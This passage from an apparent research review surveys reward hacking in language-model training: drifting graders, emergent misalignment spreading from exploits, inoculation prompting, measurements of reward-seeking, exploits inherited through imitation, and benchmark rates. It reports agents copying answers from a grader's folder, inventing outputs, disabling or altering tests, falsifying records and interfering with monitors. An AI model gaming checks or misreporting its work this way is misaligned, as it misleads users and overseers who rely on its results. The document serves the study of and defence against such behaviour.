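Such loops repair only the errors that the attacker finds. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or a few models. No method had succeeded against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

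### Whether graders have to change with the policy

*The Verification Horizon* concludes from its experiments that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The Qwen team argues that developers must therefore keep improving the grader alongside the policy, as the team did with the list of shortcuts in its behaviour monitor.

The report's main evidence is that clean passes fell late in the coding run without a monitor, and that a policy padded its web pages to get higher scores from static judges.

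Other work found that graders become less reliable as models improve. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language-model grader without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from the strongest. That study compared different models, not stages of one training run, but in another study a step-scoring model lost accuracy as training proceeded. The survey treats such decline as a hypothesis for graders with a trusted answer key or tests.

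In the Qwen experiments, policies exploited two flawed graders, which is not enough to establish the claim about every fixed reward. The main comparison is between a monitor that the team kept updating and no monitor. Without a third run in which the list of shortcuts stayed the same, we can't tell how much the updates contributed. The team addressed padded web pages with a better grader that operated the page, and the report describes no need to change that grader as the policy improved. For large coding projects, the team lists training the evaluator and the policy together as future work.

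The definition by Skalse and colleagues doesn't support the report's claim that reward hacking is inevitable. A footnote adds Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. The theorem limits what any grader can do, but it doesn't imply that a particular grader gets worse as the policy improves.

Some fixed graders also remained usable throughout the experiments that used them. Training with the exact arithmetic grader led to high accuracy after 500 updates, and the loose Python tests didn't reward a growing share of wrong programs over 800 updates. But those policies were small and the tasks were short.

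The Qwen team also counts a reward as ineffective when it no longer distinguishes between attempts. This can happen even with a perfect grader if every attempt succeeds. Training then requires harder tasks, and changing the grader wouldn't help.

A reward can change with the policy and still become less accurate. In one run in the survey, the policy's own majority answer was used as the answer key, so the reward changed throughout training. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. An updated grader needs new information about which attempts are correct, from audits, a clearer specification or people who have used the result.

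## How exploited rewards affect behaviour beyond the training task

Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic policies learned a trick that worked on every sum, while Chuyifei Zhang's loose Python tests mostly rewarded mistakes that the models already made. Both studies tested each policy on the kind of task it was trained on, but deployed agents face many other kinds.

If training rewards the refund agent for telling customers that a failed payment went through, the agent might learn only to make this false claim when a payment fails. It might instead learn to work out what a grader checks and supply it, which would also affect how it writes code or fills in a spreadsheet. Or it might become less honest with everyone, whether or not there is a grader. Experiments have produced each of these results, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which one will occur.

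### From bad code to bad conduct

The broadest spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task first appeared in models that learned by imitation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a model learned to write code with security holes and not to mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers want.

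Milder examples can have a similar effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) cites work by Taylor and colleagues in which models that imitated a large set of low-stakes exploits went on to exploit new kinds of graders. In some cases, the models also behaved harmfully in unrelated ways.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports that reward exploitation learned during reinforcement learning spread to other behaviour. The Anthropic researchers gave a model knowledge of possible exploits and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where it learned to exploit the graders. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says this also drastically increased the rates of deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research.

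Safety training based on human feedback then removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A refund agent with the same history could give good answers to questions about honesty and still falsify a payment record once it had the tools.

A later Anthropic experiment found a narrower effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model hacked systems and cheated on benchmarks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version on tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but it stopped refusing such requests when the prompt mentioned a grade and the model could see a grader. Its bad behaviour therefore seems to depend on signs of grading. These are common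 in an agent's work because many real coding projects come with tests.

Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to its reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results outside health.

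### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of bad behaviour beyond the training task by stating in the training prompt that exploiting the grader is acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learns the exploit, but it shows much less of the other bad behaviour.

One explanation is that the prompt changes what the reward reinforces. Without the prompt, a model that exploits the reward also goes against what the developer wanted, so training may strengthen a general disregard for developers' wishes. If the prompt is included, the model is following an instruction when it uses the same exploit. Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works, and the method's developers recommend it only as one defence among several.

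Dubiński and colleagues found that this remedy and two others can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained by imitation. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they felt bored on a fishing trip.

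Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under standard questioning. The researchers also asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data. With only 20% insecure code in training, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were then misaligned. Code-related prompts could also bring back misalignment in models trained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code.

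With inoculation prompting, the training instruction could trigger the bad behaviour. Harmless instructions of a similar form could also trigger it, even some with the opposite meaning. A shop that trained its agent with "any method that passes the check is fine" might therefore bring back the bad behaviour by writing "only use methods we would approve". The effect was weaker when the models learned from their own outputs or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so the effect may be weaker there too, but these experiments didn't test it.

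Giving the model a general belief that exploits are acceptable doesn't work as a substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that rewarded exploits. The documents didn't prevent the wider misalignment, so an instruction for the task at hand may matter more than what the model has read about exploits in general.

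After a faulty grader is fixed, a policy that learned to exploit it can also relearn the exploit quickly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) took a policy that was already exploiting its grader and trained it with correct rewards for 80 steps, which reduced its exploit rate to 3%. When the faulty grader returned, the rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for the original model. A developer who fixes a grader late in training and sees the exploits stop may therefore still have a policy that will quickly exploit the next faulty grader.

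### Whether more training favours the grader

A policy that does good work may be trying to do what the user wants or what it expects the grader to reward. When the grader rewards what the user wants, both aims lead to the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about the grader to test which aim it follows. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on these beliefs.

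The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Neither set showed a model acting on them. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

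gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit R = log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The grader's preference must conflict with the users' preference because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

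Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

They then compared four stages of the training run that produced OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late stages. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

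In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete the task. The documents described either a grader that rewards completion and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
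|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards completion hardly changed the late model's behaviour, since the model had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most attempts. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report, beliefs about the grader again had a much larger effect on the late model.

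These results don't show that wrong rewards caused the change, because a policy could also learn to follow a grader that is always right. Two models from the safety organisation Redwood Research provide a closer test. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to pass by altering the tests. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had learned something more general than that exploit. But the comparison didn't include a version trained on the same tasks with protected tests, so it can't separate the effect of the exploits from that of the training itself.

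The evidence about how behaviour changes during training also comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. On longer tasks, models may not recall what the documents taught them, which would make them look less reward-seeking than they are.

### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

Training can make a trait more common even if the grader never checks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, where each attempt leaves copies in proportion to its reward, the equation is

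change in the trait's average = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

Suppose three of eight refund attempts pass, and the agent apologises at length in two of the three passes and one of the five failures. The covariance between passing and apologising at length is 2/8 − (3/8 × 3/8) ≈ 0.11. Dividing by the average reward of 0.375 gives about 0.29, which is how much the share of attempts with long apologies would rise, from 38% to 67%, if training kept only the passing attempts. A real update moves the policy in the same direction, but only part of the way. In language models trained with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched the measured changes in traits.

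A habit of working out what the grader checks could spread in this way. Suppose a training run contains 100 kinds of task, each with a different grader error. A trick that exploits one error earns reward on 1% of the tasks, while a general habit of looking for errors could earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can become the dominant behaviour even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough.

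Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, make a similar prediction in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). In their mathematical framework, if the amount of computing is fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Doing each task as intended also works across environments, at least where the graders are right. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns. That may depend on how often the graders are wrong and how hard it is to do the tasks as intended. The o3 comparison doesn't test the prediction, because its stages differ in the amount of training and the researchers didn't vary the diversity of the tasks.

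### Exploits inherited from another model

Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by having it imitate a stronger model's attempts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this imitation can pass exploits from one model to another. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that checks the answer. The reward comes from this editable check, while the researchers measure true success with a separate check.

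The researchers first trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone. Only two learned to exploit the check, and the other six improved at the puzzle. The researchers then collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They kept only the 15,599 attempts that passed the editable check, as is common when filtering training data. About 1.2% of these were exploits, which the filter couldn't remove because they had passed the check.

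The six resistant models imitated this data and then went through reinforcement learning. They almost never exploited the check when the second stage began, so a test at that point would have found little wrong. During that stage, the exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

The smaller models' resistance depended partly on the share of exploits in the data. When Khalifa and colleagues raised that share to between 5% and 20% of 2,000 examples, Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80%. The examples also influenced which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on them, disabled the check, while a model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the puzzle's target. Exploits learned on the puzzles also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems.

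Real training data can contain more bad examples than this, as the wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's data show. But training on ordinary mistakes may not teach a model to cheat.

A stylistic quirk spread between OpenAI's models in a similar way, according to Rogero's summary of the company's April 2026 account, *Where the Goblins Came From*. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it scored outputs that mentioned goblins and the like higher than similar outputs that didn't. The trained models mentioned such creatures more often, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models. The habit appeared in several versions of ChatGPT. As in the GPT-4o episode, rewarding a pleasant manner had an unintended effect. A reward model's bias towards confident wording could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than goblins.

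### Models that hardly learn to exploit

Other researchers have had trouble getting models to learn exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberately faulty grader. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle deduce the fault. The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mostly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Some apparent exploits were genuine but incorrect solutions that passed because the tests were weak.

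EleutherAI then trained models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The same training can therefore lead one model to exploit new graders unprompted, while another does so mainly when asked.

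### How often existing agents exploit graders

Thaman measured exploits by 13 existing models on tasks that also had honest solutions. In one task, the agent had to search a large log for certain entries. OpenAI's o3 copied the correct answers from the grader's index, which was in a neighbouring folder. In another, the submission only had to contain three numbers and a model file to pass the check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented the numbers and left the file empty.

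The harder versions of the tasks offered the same opportunities for exploits but required more honest work. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training. V3 then learned mainly by imitation, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. This makes reinforcement learning a likely cause of the difference, but their later training also differed in other ways, and V3 had more training in how to behave as an assistant.

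The small percentages should be read with caution because they don't seem to fit the sample sizes. Thaman describes 60 separately scored steps per model in each of four task families, plus 35 chains of linked tasks in all. Even if every chain belonged to one family, a single exploit would give that family a rate above 1%, but the reported rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8% in each family. The direction of the difference, which is the same in all four families, is therefore more credible than its exact size.

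Exploits became much more common when the chains reached five tasks, the length at which the agent first faced a check on data it couldn't see. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient, so a monitor that relied on these justifications would miss the other 28%.

Thaman also made the environment stricter, which removed most of the exploits. Protecting the grading code and enforcing strict output formats reduced them by 41.5% when used alone, and limiting the files an agent could read reduced them by 36.9% when used alone. Instructions seem to help less. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, which Rogero reproduces, a model exploited its task in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the model was asked not to cheat, and rose to 95% when it was asked to use only the methods the designer had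 probably intended. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

Results are mixed on whether more capable models exploit graders more often. According to Rogero, a report from Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while *ImpossibleBench*, which uses tasks with no honest solution, found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. *SpecBench* found that more capable models exploit graders less often, but its measure also counts ordinary programming faults, so a model that is better at programming would score lower without being any more honest.

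Reward hacking rates among the newest models vary widely by developer. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tested agents in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward hacking rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%. Models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and several other developers had rates of 10% or more. Gray Swan recommends a rate very close to zero, because agents encounter opportunities to reward hack many times a day.
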